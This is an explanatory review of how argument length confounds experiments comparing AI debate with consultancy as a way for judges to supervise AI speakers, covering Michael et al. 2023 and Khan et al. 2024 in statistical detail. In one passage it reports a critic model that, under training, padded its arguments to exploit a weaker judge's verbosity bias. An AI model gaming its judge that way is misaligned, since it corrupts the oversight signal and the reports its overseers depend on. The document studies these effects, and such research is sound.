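Matching can also show how much of an improvement is due to length. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model wrote 267 words on average instead of 184. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained at matched length. For the smallest Tülu 2 model, matching removed about a third of the gain.

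Hu and colleagues acknowledge that matching has its own drawback. Rewriting a baseline answer to fit a word range may make it better or worse for reasons other than length. Doubling a consultant's word limit to match a debate has the same problem.

### The same regression in a debate

A debate judge also compares two texts, so the method is easy to apply to debate. The correct side replaces the tested model, and the wrong side replaces the baseline. Here are 200 invented debates, grouped by how much more the correct side wrote than the wrong side.

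| Correct side's words minus wrong side's | Debates | Correct side won | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| +100 | 140 | 126 | 90% |
| All | 200 | 166 | 83% |

The odds that the correct side wins are 1 to 1 in the first row, 3 to 1 in the second and 9 to 1 in the third, so they triple with every extra 100 words. A logistic regression of "the correct side won" on the length difference therefore gives *b* = ln 3, or about 1.10 per 100 words. The value of *a* is also 1.10, which corresponds to 75% accuracy at zero difference. The raw figure of 83% is eight points higher because the correct side usually wrote more. With only 200 debates, the corrected figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 66% to 82%.

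The 75% is an estimate of how often this judge would be right if both sides wrote the same amount. It does not show that the other eight points came from bias. The correct side may have written more because the story contained more evidence for its answer, and the judge may have been right to find that evidence convincing. Length is then a mediator, meaning that being correct leads to longer arguments, which lead to more wins. Dubois and colleagues also describe length as a mediator, and remove its effect because they consider it undesirable in a chatbot ranking. In a debate about a story the judge can't read, some of that effect comes from the judge learning what the story says.

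Easy questions can distort the estimate in another way. If a story clearly answers a question, the correct side may have more to quote, and the judge may find the decision easy regardless of length. The regression's estimate of the length effect would then include wins that were due to the easy question. Adding a term for each question would help, as the instruction term does in AlpacaEval, but only if the experiment includes several debates on the same question. Counting quoted and unquoted words separately would help distinguish evidence from talk.

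### Adjusting between protocols

Controlling for length is much riskier when comparing debate with consultancy than when comparing two sides of a debate, because the protocol itself largely determines the length of the transcript. If debates and consultancies are put into a single regression, with one term for the protocol and another for transcript length, the protocol term may not measure the advantage of debate with length held constant.

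Suppose judges are right in 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies, and that debate transcripts run to 900 words and consultancy transcripts to 450. Suppose also that, within each protocol, every extra 100 words raises accuracy by two points because the speakers quote more of the story. The length adjustment then attributes nine points of the ten-point gap to the extra 450 words and only one to debate itself. But the judge saw those extra words because debate has a second speaker. If that speaker presented evidence that a lone consultant would have omitted, the adjustment has removed most of what debate contributed.

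The ten-point figure includes everything that debate changes, so it is the relevant one for someone choosing between the two protocols as the experimenters ran them. The one-point figure comes closer to measuring whether rebuttal helps a judge who reads a fixed amount of text. Neither figure shows whether the additional words were evidence or padding.

Even the narrower question is hard to answer with a regression if the two protocols produce transcripts of very different lengths. If every speaker has the same length limit, as in the study by Carro and colleagues, and uses all of it, then all debates have one length and all consultancies another. A regression then cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the protocol. If lengths vary a little within each protocol, the regression will produce an estimate, but that estimate depends on extending a trend across lengths for which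 there are no data.

In the invented example, suppose that each extra 100 words adds three points of accuracy among the consultancies, which run from 350 to 450 words, but only one point among the debates, which run from 800 to 900. If the consultancy trend holds across the 450-word difference, length accounts for 13.5 points, and debate appears 3.5 points worse than consultancy. If the debate trend holds instead, length accounts for 4.5 points, and debate appears 5.5 points better. No transcripts of either kind fall between 450 and 800 words, so the data give no basis for choosing between the two estimates.

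The trend between length and accuracy within a protocol can also be misleading. Where judges choose when to stop, they may ask for more rounds on hard questions, so longer transcripts go with more mistakes. In a regression, length would then appear to reduce accuracy, even though the extra text did no harm. Since debates are longer, adjusting for length would increase debate's estimated advantage.

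No published study appears to have compared debate with consultancy after adjusting for transcript length. Michael and colleagues, for example, tested the gap between human debate and human consultancy with a comparison of two proportions (p = 0.04), which does not adjust for length. The closest analysis is in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), which studies how language models rank arguments from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against various positions. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* sorts the arguments into four groups by length. With a plain prompt, the models did best on short arguments and worse on longer ones, with a slight recovery among the longest. Worked examples or step-by-step reasoning made these differences smaller. The study does not include consultancy or estimate performance at equal length.

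### Randomising the word limit

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by assigning word limits at random within each protocol. Difficult questions then receive short and long limits equally often, and the two protocols can have the same range of transcript lengths. A simple version uses two limits for each protocol, illustrated again with invented accuracies for three-round sessions.

| Protocol | 450 words in total | 900 words in total |
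|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 70% (150 words a turn) | 72% (300 words a turn) |
| Debate | 76% (75 words a turn) | 80% (150 words a turn) |

If all speakers get 150 words a turn, debate leads consultancy by ten points. At equal total length, it leads by six points with short transcripts and eight with long ones, so two to four of the ten points come from the amount of text. Doubling the limits helps debate more than consultancy here, and a regression with a single length term would not capture this difference. The grid includes matches by words per turn and by total length, so researchers would not have to argue about which is fairer.

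The drawback is that an experiment would need about 850 judgments in each of those two cells to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 76%. That many judgments would be cheap to collect from a language model but expensive to collect from people.

Speakers who are randomly assigned a length limit still choose how much to write within it. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate and several other ways of using a model to solve problems had the same ceiling of 960 generated tokens. The debate agents used about 85% of the tokens allowed for rebuttals but only about 15% of those allowed for closing statements. A randomised experiment should therefore compare transcripts by assigned limit. Sorting them by actual length would bring back the original problem, since speakers choose that length themselves.

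Word limits are more useful than later adjustment when a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote more and more until it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's verbosity bias. Correcting the accuracy figures afterwards would not have changed what the critic learned. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the solver and critic in balance but left the critic too little room to explain subtle errors.

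The closest experiment to a randomised test of length in debate varied the length of one side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. The judges never saw the story. In some debates, the researchers made one side more verbose, equally often the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. They left other debates unaltered or used them to test jargon, fallacies or anchoring, in which a speaker keeps returning to an early point.

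Their regression has the same form as the debate formula, except that the researchers set the length difference themselves. Verbosity raised the log-odds of choosing the longer side by 0.475, enough to win about 62% of otherwise even debates. On the same scale, Xu and colleagues' estimate for elaboration was much higher for Llama 3.1 8B and lower for GPT-5.1. The shift towards the verbose side was 11.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3; p = 0.052, or 0.209 after correction for testing four kinds of manipulation). Only 72 people judged the verbose debates, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to very large.

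The estimate is also a poor measure of the effect of padding, because the verbose side gave a second reason for its accusation, with additional facts from the story. A judge who cannot see the story has good grounds to consider these. Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates with six language models, and kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. This selection probably makes the effect larger than it would be in ordinary debates where one side writes more.

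## Michael et al. 2023: human debaters and a doubled limit for the consultant

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in a study they ran at New York University between February and August 2023. They limited how much the speakers could write in each round and let the judge decide how many rounds to have. The 19 participants served as both speakers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. GPT-4 replaced the human speakers in some sessions, but the judge was always a person. The 413 sessions consisted of 154 human debates, 96 human consultancies, 87 GPT-4 debates and 76 GPT-4 consultancies.

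### Limits on each turn and a price for each round

A debater could write 750 characters a turn, roughly 130 words, of which up to 250 characters could be verified quotations from the story. The consultant's limits were twice as high, at 1,500 and 500 characters. A round of either protocol could therefore hold the same amount of argument and reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. The researchers chose these limits after pilot sessions because speakers did not always use the extra space when limits were longer, and shorter limits sometimes left too little room for a coherent argument.

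Each session began with the judge reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. In a debate, both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and in later rounds they wrote in turn. In a consultancy, the judge and the consultant alternated. After every round the judge gave new probabilities, could write up to 750 characters of questions or comments, and chose whether to stop. The judge's score was

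score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who ends at 50% after one round scores −1. One who ends with 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15, and one who ends with 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.32.

The penalty of 0.05 is small enough that a well-calibrated judge who is 90% confident gains from another round if it is likely to raise that confidence to 92%. The penalty also did not reduce the judges' pay, since the researchers paid them by the hour and used the scores only for a leaderboard. The penalty did not apply to debaters, because a debater who expected to lose might then have argued badly to end the session sooner.

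### Accuracy with people and with GPT-4

Judges were accurate 84% of the time in human debates and 74% in human consultancies (p = 0.04), a ten-point difference with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. With GPT-4 as the speaker, accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Judges were too trusting of human consultants and too wary of GPT-4. People who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. Judges must also have accepted about 88% of the people who argued for the correct answer, since overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%. GPT-4 persuaded judges only 13% of the time when it was wrong and 74% of the time when it was right. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily that a judge could often catch it, whereas a judge who caught no lie might still doubt an honest answer.

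### Counting rounds, characters and quotations

The paper's abstract describes debates as 68% as long as consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of rounds, which averaged 2.7 in human debates and 4.0 in human consultancies. Rounds are a poor measure of length here because the average debate round contained more text, with two debaters together using 88% of their allowance and a consultant using 67%. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives an estimate of how much the speakers wrote in a session.

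| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Characters per round | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| New quotation per round | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Characters per session (estimate) | 3,560 | 4,020 | 4,510 | 3,890 |
| New quotation per session (estimate) | 980 | 1,610 | 480 | 710 |

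By this estimate, human debates were about 11% shorter than human consultancies, not 32% shorter. The estimate excludes the judges' messages. Consultancy judges had more turns, so the gap between the complete transcripts may be a little wider.

Consultancies were longer than debates because they quoted more of the story. Debates contained 61% as much new material from the story as consultancies did, a figure the paper also gives. Excluding the new quotations, the speakers wrote slightly more in a debate (about 2,580 characters) than in a consultancy (about 2,410).

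Michael and colleagues think consultants quoted more because nobody has reason to trust a consultant's bare claims, whereas a claim in a debate gains some credibility if the opponent fails to refute it. The judges also contributed to the extra quoting. At feedback sessions during the study, participants advised consultancy judges to push for plenty of evidence, and even to request passages from the beginning and end of the story so that the consultant would use the whole 500-character allowance.

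GPT-4's debates were about 16% longer than its consultancies, but judges were no more accurate in the debates. The extra text contained little evidence. GPT-4 debates revealed less new material than GPT-4 consultancies, and 35% of the text the debaters quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% in human debates. This counts against the idea that longer transcripts help judges regardless of content. It is less informative about longer transcripts with good evidence, since GPT-4 did not produce any.

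It is also unclear what length limits GPT-4 was given. The prompts printed in the paper set the same limit for debater and consultant, 750 words with 250 of quotation, but the study's stated limits are in characters and twice as high for the consultant. GPT-4 wrote more per turn as a consultant, at 926 characters against about 594 for each debater. If it was not told about the doubled limit, that might help explain why it left 38% of the consultant's allowance unused.

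These session totals are approximate because the product of two averages can differ from the true total. If the averages per round weight every session equally, and long sessions tended to have short turns, the product overstates the total. The overstatement would be larger for consultancies than for debates because their number of rounds varied more (a standard deviation of 2.4, against 1.1). The error need not be large. For example, with a hypothetical correlation of −0.3 between the number of rounds and characters per round, and a standard deviation of 200 characters per round, the ratio moves only from 89% to 90%. If the averages weight every round equally, the products are exact apart from rounding.

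The estimated quotations come to 3.5% of the average story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy. These match the shares the paper reports, but the researchers may have multiplied the same averages to get them. Anyone can replace these estimates with an exact count from the study's data, which Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released through the university's archive as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*.

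### When the judge decides the length

When judges can end a session at any time, its length can affect their accuracy, since another round may reveal the quotation that settles the question. But length also depends on how the session is going. Judges ask for another round because they are still unsure, so a hard question or an evasive speaker can produce a long transcript.

Michael and colleagues include transcripts of a debate and a consultancy on the same question, about why a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. In the debate, one debater quoted the passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and after three rounds the judge put 99% on the correct answer. The consultant argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The consultancy lasted 11 rounds and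 included long quotations about the arms sale, but the consultant never mentioned the planted invoice. The judge suspected that evidence was missing but ended at 60% on the wrong answer.

The limits allowed 4,500 characters of argument in that debate and 16,500 in that consultancy. The judge both kept asking questions and made the mistake because no opponent was there to supply the missing passage, so it would be odd to blame the mistake on the consultancy's length.

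Long consultancies could also succeed. In another example, about humans altered to live on other planets, the judge noticed gaps between the consultant's quotations and repeatedly asked for the missing lines. After nine rounds, the judge had learned that hardly anyone wanted the alteration and put 90% on the correct answer. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations and describe this success as atypical.

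The researchers also labelled the likely causes of every mistake in the human sessions. They blamed six of the 24 debate mistakes (25%) and two of the 25 consultancy mistakes (8%) on a judge who stopped after one round. In one of these debates, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other, having decided that any follow-up was unlikely. In another 8% of debate mistakes and 4% of consultancy mistakes, the judge changed sides and stopped at once.

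If a second round had corrected all eight one-round mistakes, accuracy would have been about 88% in debates and 76% in consultancies, and debate's lead would have grown from 10 points to 12. Early stopping therefore seems to have held debate back more than consultancy. But the researchers labelled only sessions in which the judge was wrong. Many judges may have stopped after one round on easy questions and been right, so it is unclear from the labels whether one-round sessions had a higher error rate than others.

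Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first one and whenever the judge changes their mind, or giving judges a stronger incentive to be right. They think the effort of judging another round may have discouraged judges from continuing, in addition to the 0.05-point penalty. In consultancy, the most common problem was a dishonest consultant withholding the decisive evidence, which occurred in 52% of the mistakes. More rounds would be less certain to help there, because a judge can ask for more text but has to guess which part of the story is missing.

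The round penalty accounts for little of the difference in the judges' scores. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, a gap of 0.35, and the 1.3 extra rounds in a consultancy lowered the score by only about 0.07. The rest of the gap comes from the judges' final probabilities. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, but confident mistakes lower the score so much that these judges would have done better, on average, to declare both answers equally likely at the start and stop.

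### Why adding length to the analysis would not help

If judges decide when to stop, comparing only debates and consultancies that lasted the same number of rounds can be badly wrong. In this invented example, debate is ten points more accurate than consultancy on both easy and hard questions, and judges ask for two extra rounds when a question is hard.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2 rounds, 95% correct | 4 rounds, 85% correct |
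| Hard questions | 4 rounds, 75% correct | 6 rounds, 65% correct |

Among sessions with four rounds, judges are right in 75% of debates and 85% of consultancies. Debate now appears worse because this compares debates on hard questions with consultancies on easy ones.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that conditioning on a variable the treatment affects can bias the estimated effect by any amount and in either direction. In their example, a civics course makes some pupils more interested in politics. Pupils who remain uninterested after the course differ from pupils who are uninterested without having taken it, so comparing the two groups gives a misleading estimate of the course's effect. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals, 35 conditioned on a variable that the treatment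 might have affected. In the debate experiment, the protocol is the treatment and the number of rounds is such a variable.

Michael and colleagues did not make this mistake. Their statistical check is a logistic regression with terms for each setting (human debate, human consultancy and the two GPT-4 versions), each judge's general skill and each judge's skill in that setting. It has no term for length. They included the judge terms because the mix of judges changed during the study. For a judge of average skill, the model's estimates correspond to about 86% accuracy in human debates and 75% in human consultancies, and the difference remains just significant (p = 0.049). The check makes it less likely that the difference arose because better judges happened to judge more of the debates, but it does not address length.

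It also does not remove every effect of timing. The researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June, about four months after data collection began. When regular feedback sessions started, participants were already practised at debate but still learning how to judge a consultancy. Their inexperience with consultancy could explain some of its extra rounds.

Fixing the number of rounds in advance avoids the problem, and later experiments generally do this. Carro and colleagues, for example, used the same number of rounds in both protocols and kept turns short enough to hold their participants' attention. But Michael and colleagues argue that debaters are more careful with the truth when there could always be another round in which an opponent exposes a lie, and a fixed number rules this out. Earlier experiments on QuALITY with only one or two turns found no significant benefit from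 debate, which fits this argument. However, judges in those experiments could also skim the story for 90 seconds, so they needed the debaters less.

### Length explanations ruled out and left open

The study gives good evidence that human debate did not outperform consultancy by showing the judge more text. Debate judges read somewhat less than consultancy judges, by the best available estimate, and saw much less of the hidden story in verified quotations. The difference in quotation is especially useful evidence because verified passages are the part of a longer transcript most likely to help a judge.

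The consultant's doubled limit may help explain why consultants with the wrong answer won 40% of their cases. Each human debater wrote about 660 characters a turn and 1,780 a session, while each consultant wrote about 1,000 a turn and 4,020 a session. Consultancy judges therefore read more than twice as much from a single advocate as debate judges did, which could have helped these consultants if long arguments persuade regardless of merit.

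The acceptance rates put a rough limit on that effect. The earlier model assumes that a consultant's extra length multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same amount whether the consultant is right or wrong. Under that assumption, removing the effect would lower both acceptance rates, which were about 88% when the consultant was right and 40% when the consultant was wrong. Accuracy would peak at about 77%, with acceptance rates of about 77% and 23%. A general preference for long speeches could therefore account for at most about three points of debate's ten-point lead.

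The three-point ceiling assumes that length helps honest and dishonest consultants equally. A dishonest consultant may gain more from the extra space, for example by overwhelming the judge with accurate but irrelevant quotations. The consultant in the Pashkov session did something like this. If dishonest consultants do gain more, the doubled limit could explain more than three points. The study has no consultancies with a 750-character limit for comparison.

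A preference for length could also have affected the debate results. The published averages combine the two debaters, so they do not show whether the one with the correct answer usually wrote more. If so, a judge who favoured the longer side would have been right more often than the arguments warranted. The 750-character limit restricts this effect, since debaters used most of their allowance on average. The released transcripts could be used to check for it directly.

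## Khan et al. 2024: equal transcripts and direct tests of length

Michael and colleagues let judges end each session and never varied the word limits, so their data cannot show the effect of length alone. Khan and colleagues used language models as speakers, fixed the number of rounds in advance, and tested different argument lengths on both model and human judges. They also ran sessions with more rounds and sessions in which the speakers could only quote.

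The task was the hidden-story test on QuALITY, with questions chosen more strictly than those in the HARD subset. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the hurried readers had answered it correctly. In each round, the debaters wrote simultaneously after reading the earlier rounds. To make speakers more persuasive, the researchers mostly used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model, the preference model, picks the one most likely to persuade a judge. Some speakers instead used critique and refinement, revising a draft in response to another model's criticism.

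### A tournament between word limits

Khan and colleagues noticed that arguments revised through critique and refinement were often much longer and won more often, but they could not tell whether the arguments were better or just longer. They therefore ran a tournament with six debaters, created by telling Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The debaters argued over 291 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and their Elo ratings rose notably with word count. The paper charts these ratings but does not state them in the text.

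Chance is unlikely to explain a notable rise. If the tournament followed the paper's usual format, each pair of debaters debated every question twice, swapping answers the second time, for a total of 582 debates per pair. With that many debates, the random error in a win rate is at most about four percentage points either way, or roughly 28 rating points for an even match.

The ratings do not support Khan and colleagues' conclusion that the judge preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones, because they are based on wins with correct and incorrect answers alike and do not measure truthfulness. The longer arguments also differed in content, which a padding test tries to hold fixed. The debater prompt gives an estimate of about 100 words for a short paragraph and one quotation. A debater with 300 words could therefore present about three quotations for every one from an opponent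 with 100, and a judge who cannot see the story has good reason to find the extra quotations convincing. The rise in ratings probably reflects both verbosity bias and a sensible response to evidence, in unknown proportions.

### Why length matters more between unequal debaters

A judge's preference for length distorts results most when one debater consistently writes more than the other. Khan and colleagues calculate Elo ratings from cross-play, in which different debaters debate each other, but measure judge accuracy in self-play, in which both debaters are copies of the same model with the same instructions.

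The earlier debate formula shows the difference. Suppose debaters X and Y argue equally well, and the correct side wins 82% of debates at equal length. Suppose also that X always writes enough more than Y to shift the total by 1 in its favour. X then wins 92% of debates when it has the correct answer and 38% when it has the wrong one. Its average win rate is 65%, which gives it a rating 108 points above Y's although it argues no better. But when two copies of X debate each other, they write at the same length, and the judge is right 82% of the time, just as with two copies of Y.

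An error of 108 points would be large in the main tournament, which had 20 debaters and never paired a model with its own copy. On Khan and colleagues' scale, plain Claude 2.1 is rated 0, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 sampling 79, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling 141. The 62-point gap between the last two corresponds to a win rate of 59%. A consistent length advantage of 0.36 in log-odds would be enough to produce that gap, and Liu and colleagues estimated a higher value, 0.475, for verbose arguments before human judges.

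Two copies of a model share any habit of writing at length, so the habit can't favour either copy. They can still write different amounts in a given debate, which affects accuracy in the ways described earlier.

This matters for the paper's best-known claim, that judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive. Khan et al. found a strong correlation between a debater's rating in cross-play and the judge's accuracy in self-play. If some debaters had gained rating points only by padding their arguments, judge accuracy in their self-play debates would not have risen with their ratings, and the correlation would have been weaker. Length could contribute to the correlation only if longer arguments also revealed more of the story, raising both ratings and accuracy.

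The rankings in the main tournament did not simply follow length either. Models that used critique and refinement tended to write more words, but models that used best-of-N sampling usually beat them. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the best-of-4 version of GPT-4-Turbo won 57% of its debates against the version that chose among 16 critiques, and the same match between two versions of Claude 2.1 had the same result. The researchers had introduced strict word limits by then, so the differences in length were much smaller than in the tournament that compared word limits.

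### Getting models to keep to a limit

When the models were asked for a given number of words, their arguments usually centred on that length but varied a good deal around it. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words too many, while GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate. Khan and colleagues therefore asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument outside a range of 70 to 150. They doubled all three figures for consultants.

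| | Words requested per turn | Words accepted per turn | Three-round transcript at the requested length | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 100 | 70–150 | 600 | 420–900 |
| Consultancy | 200 | 140–300 | 600 | 420–900 |

The paper describes its transcripts as limited to 900 words, but most were probably closer to 600 because GPT-4-Turbo, the speaker in the main experiments, stayed near the 100-word target as a debater. Consultancy transcripts also contained questions to the consultant, which GPT-4-Turbo asked in the version that people judged without taking part. The corresponding debates had no questions, so people judging a consultancy may have had slightly more text to read.

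The filter works by rejection sampling. The speaker writes three arguments for every one that best-of-N sampling needs, so best-of-16 sampling starts with 48. A program removes those outside the word range, and the preference model chooses among the rest. If fewer than 16 remain, the program fills the gap with rejected arguments, cutting any that are too long and adding a notice that it has done so. If a cut falls inside a quotation, the program closes the quotation so that the remaining words can still be checked against the story.

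These limits still allow one debater to write more than twice as much as the other, since 70 and 150 words are both acceptable. Best-of-16 sampling could push arguments towards the upper limit, because the preference model in the final experiments was GPT-4-Turbo, which had favoured longer arguments as a judge. This effect seems to have been weak, since GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stayed close to the target length.

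Critique and refinement made the word limits harder to enforce. Debaters given five suggestions by a critic tried to include all of them and stopped following the limit, so Khan and colleagues restricted critics to two suggestions and 150 words.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) later had the same difficulty with newer models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* describes their system for competitive debates with spoken speeches of two or four minutes. The team estimated a speaking rate of 130 words a minute, which gives budgets of 260 and 520 words, but found that the models had trouble following a length constraint. A word count also predicts speaking time only roughly.

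Wang and colleagues used a program that converts each draft to speech, times it, and searches for a word budget that leads the model to write a speech of the right duration. If a request for 520 words produced a speech that ran over, for example, the program would request a new draft with a smaller word budget. In the evaluation, they also cut any speech that exceeded the time limit back to the last sentence that fit.

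Cutting the end off a speech equalizes length but penalizes a debater who is bad at judging length, since the missing sentences may contain the best evidence. Rejection sampling mostly avoids this problem because a speech is cut only if sampling fails to produce a complete argument of acceptable length. Both methods apply the limit to the finished text. A study that only states a word limit in the prompt, as in the QuALITY debates with an unenforced 100-word limit mentioned earlier, needs to report how much the speakers actually wrote.

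### Short and long arguments before human judges

Khan and colleagues also tested length with human judges. They recruited 30 judges, trained them on easier questions and kept 21, based on how often each agreed with other judges and how well each explained their decisions. Before the main test, these judges worked through seven smaller batches of questions over five weeks. The first four batches had no enforced word limits.

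After the fourth batch, 16 judges answered a questionnaire. Nine said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six saw no difference. Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations. The preference for longer arguments could therefore have been a preference for more evidence.

Experiment 5 compared short arguments of 80–110 words with long ones of 300–350. It used 32 questions and produced 578 judgements. The researchers rotated questions among the conditions from judge to judge, so that both lengths were tested on the same questions. Experiment 6 followed a week later, with 16 questions and 318 judgements. Its stated purpose was to rule out the explanation that debate wins because its transcripts are longer, and for the first time it gave consultants twice the debaters' word limit.

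The table assumes three rounds, and that debaters and consultants in Experiment 5 had the same limits.

| | Words per debater turn | Words per consultant turn | Debate transcript | Consultancy transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 5, short | 80–110 | 80–110 | 480–660 | 240–330 |
| Experiment 5, long | 300–350 | 300–350 | 1,800–2,100 | 900–1,050 |
| Experiment 6 | up to 150 | up to 300 | up to 900 | up to 900 |

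Experiment 5 is close to the grid of randomly assigned word limits described earlier. Its long consultancies have more text than its short debates, so it directly tests the idea that debate works better because it gives the judge more to read. If the amount of text were the whole explanation, judges should have done better with the long consultancies than with the short debates.

The paper reports that judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates across all batches with GPT-4 models, and that debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both, but its text does not list the accuracy for each condition. If the 86–92% range covers both conditions of Experiment 5, people's accuracy differed by at most six percentage points between short debates and debates more than three times as long. Khan and colleagues released the judgements, so others can calculate the missing figures, including the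 comparison between long consultancies and short debates.

Even with those figures, the batches are too small to measure a modest effect. The margins below assume that judges are right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, as in the main test, that the groups within each batch are equally large, and that all judgements are independent.

| Comparison | Judgements per group | 95% margin of error |
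|---|---|---|
| Short debates against long debates, Experiment 5 | about 145 | ±7.5 points |
| Change in debate's lead from short to long, Experiment 5 | about 145 | ±12 points |
| Debate against consultancy, Experiment 6 | about 159 | ±8 points |

The true margins are probably wider, because the same judges answered many questions and each question received many judgements. Experiment 6 had only 16 questions, so a few unusual ones could noticeably change the result.

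If debate's true lead is ten points, a batch the size of Experiment 6 would show a statistically significant lead about two times in three. Experiment 6 is much less useful for showing how much length contributes to the lead. That requires a comparison with the lead when consultants have the same limit as debaters, and the earlier batches used different questions. Experiment 6 also introduced a new prompt for debaters and added critique and refinement. A lead that fell from 15 points to 10 because of the word limits would be very hard to distinguish from one that stayed the same.

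To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the lead, an experiment would need about 1,740 judgements in each of four groups, or nearly 7,000 in total. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements in the entire project.

Model judges' ratings are not a good substitute for these missing human data. In a later batch, people judged debates in which each of two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 sampling and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, argued against a copy of itself. The model judges' ratings put these debaters 139 points apart, which means the higher-rated one should win about 69% of their matches. Yet human judges had very similar results with both. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models find different things persuasive, and length may be one of them.

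### From one round to six

More rounds also make transcripts longer. Khan and colleagues ran both protocols for up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the speaker and several models as judges. If the usual word limits applied, each round added up to 300 words in either protocol, so the transcripts stayed matched in total length as their maximum rose from 300 words to 1,800.

Extra rounds improved accuracy in consultancy but not in debate. Model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate. After that, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy remained high, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore larger after one round than after six, even when both transcripts have the same word limit.

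The same results make it unlikely that the amount of text explains why debate beat consultancy with model judges. These judges were at least as accurate after two rounds of debate, which contain at most 600 words, as after three. On the 47 questions of the main human test, they were right in 76% of three-round debates and 54% of three-round consultancies, compared with 48% when they saw no arguments. A 600-word debate therefore seems to have helped them considerably more than a 900-word consultancy.

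Khan and colleagues suggest that consultancy improved because judges who kept asking questions became more skeptical of the consultant. Correct and incorrect consultants both became less persuasive over the rounds. In the earlier example, a trusting judge accepts 90% of correct consultants and 50% of incorrect ones. Dividing the odds of acceptance by 2.7 lowers these rates to 77% and 27%. Accuracy then rises from 70% to 75%, although the judge has learned nothing more about the story.

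This finding is also hard to reconcile with the idea that more words from a single advocate are always more persuasive, since the consultants wrote more in total and won less often. However, unlike a higher word limit, an additional round also brings another question from the judge, so a consultant with 300 words a turn could still be more persuasive than one with 150.

The reason debate did not improve is less clear. Khan and colleagues infer that debaters with the wrong answer become more persuasive in later rounds, but in another of their analyses, with GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model, scores fell over the rounds for arguments for the wrong answer and rose for arguments for the correct one. Those scores come from comparing each argument with a one-sentence placeholder instead of the opponent's actual reply, so they may not predict who wins a debate.

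Later rounds may have added little that was new. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong, they often found debaters repeating quotations from earlier rounds. They kept three rounds for the main experiments so that debaters could criticize each other in the second and respond in the third. The sweep used only model judges, so the best number of rounds for human judges is unknown. Seven of the 16 judges who answered the questionnaire said more than three rounds would be useful.

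### Quotations without argument

In the quotation test described earlier, with GPT-4-Turbo as both speaker and judge, the judge was most accurate when speakers could only quote. Khan and colleagues conclude that speakers' own words help the side with the wrong answer. Removing argument raised accuracy even in consultancy, where a speaker can still mislead by quoting selectively and no opponent can supply the missing context.

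The amount of evidence may also explain part of the result. In ordinary debates, a turn of 100 to 150 words has room for perhaps one or two quotations and some argument. A speaker who may only quote could fill the whole turn with quotations from the story. If both debaters did this for three rounds, they could quote 900 words, about a sixth of a typical 7,000-token story. The paper does not report how long the quotation-only transcripts were, so the benefit of removing argument can't be separated from the possible benefit of adding evidence. A cleaner test would keep the number of quoted words constant and vary the argument around them.

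Other data from the study also suggest that evidence matters more than length within a strict word limit. Among debaters based on the same model, the stronger ones used more verified quotations and tended to use longer ones. GPT-4-Turbo debaters had the highest ratings and kept closest to 100 words. If they had been winning by writing more, their arguments should have been near the 150-word limit.

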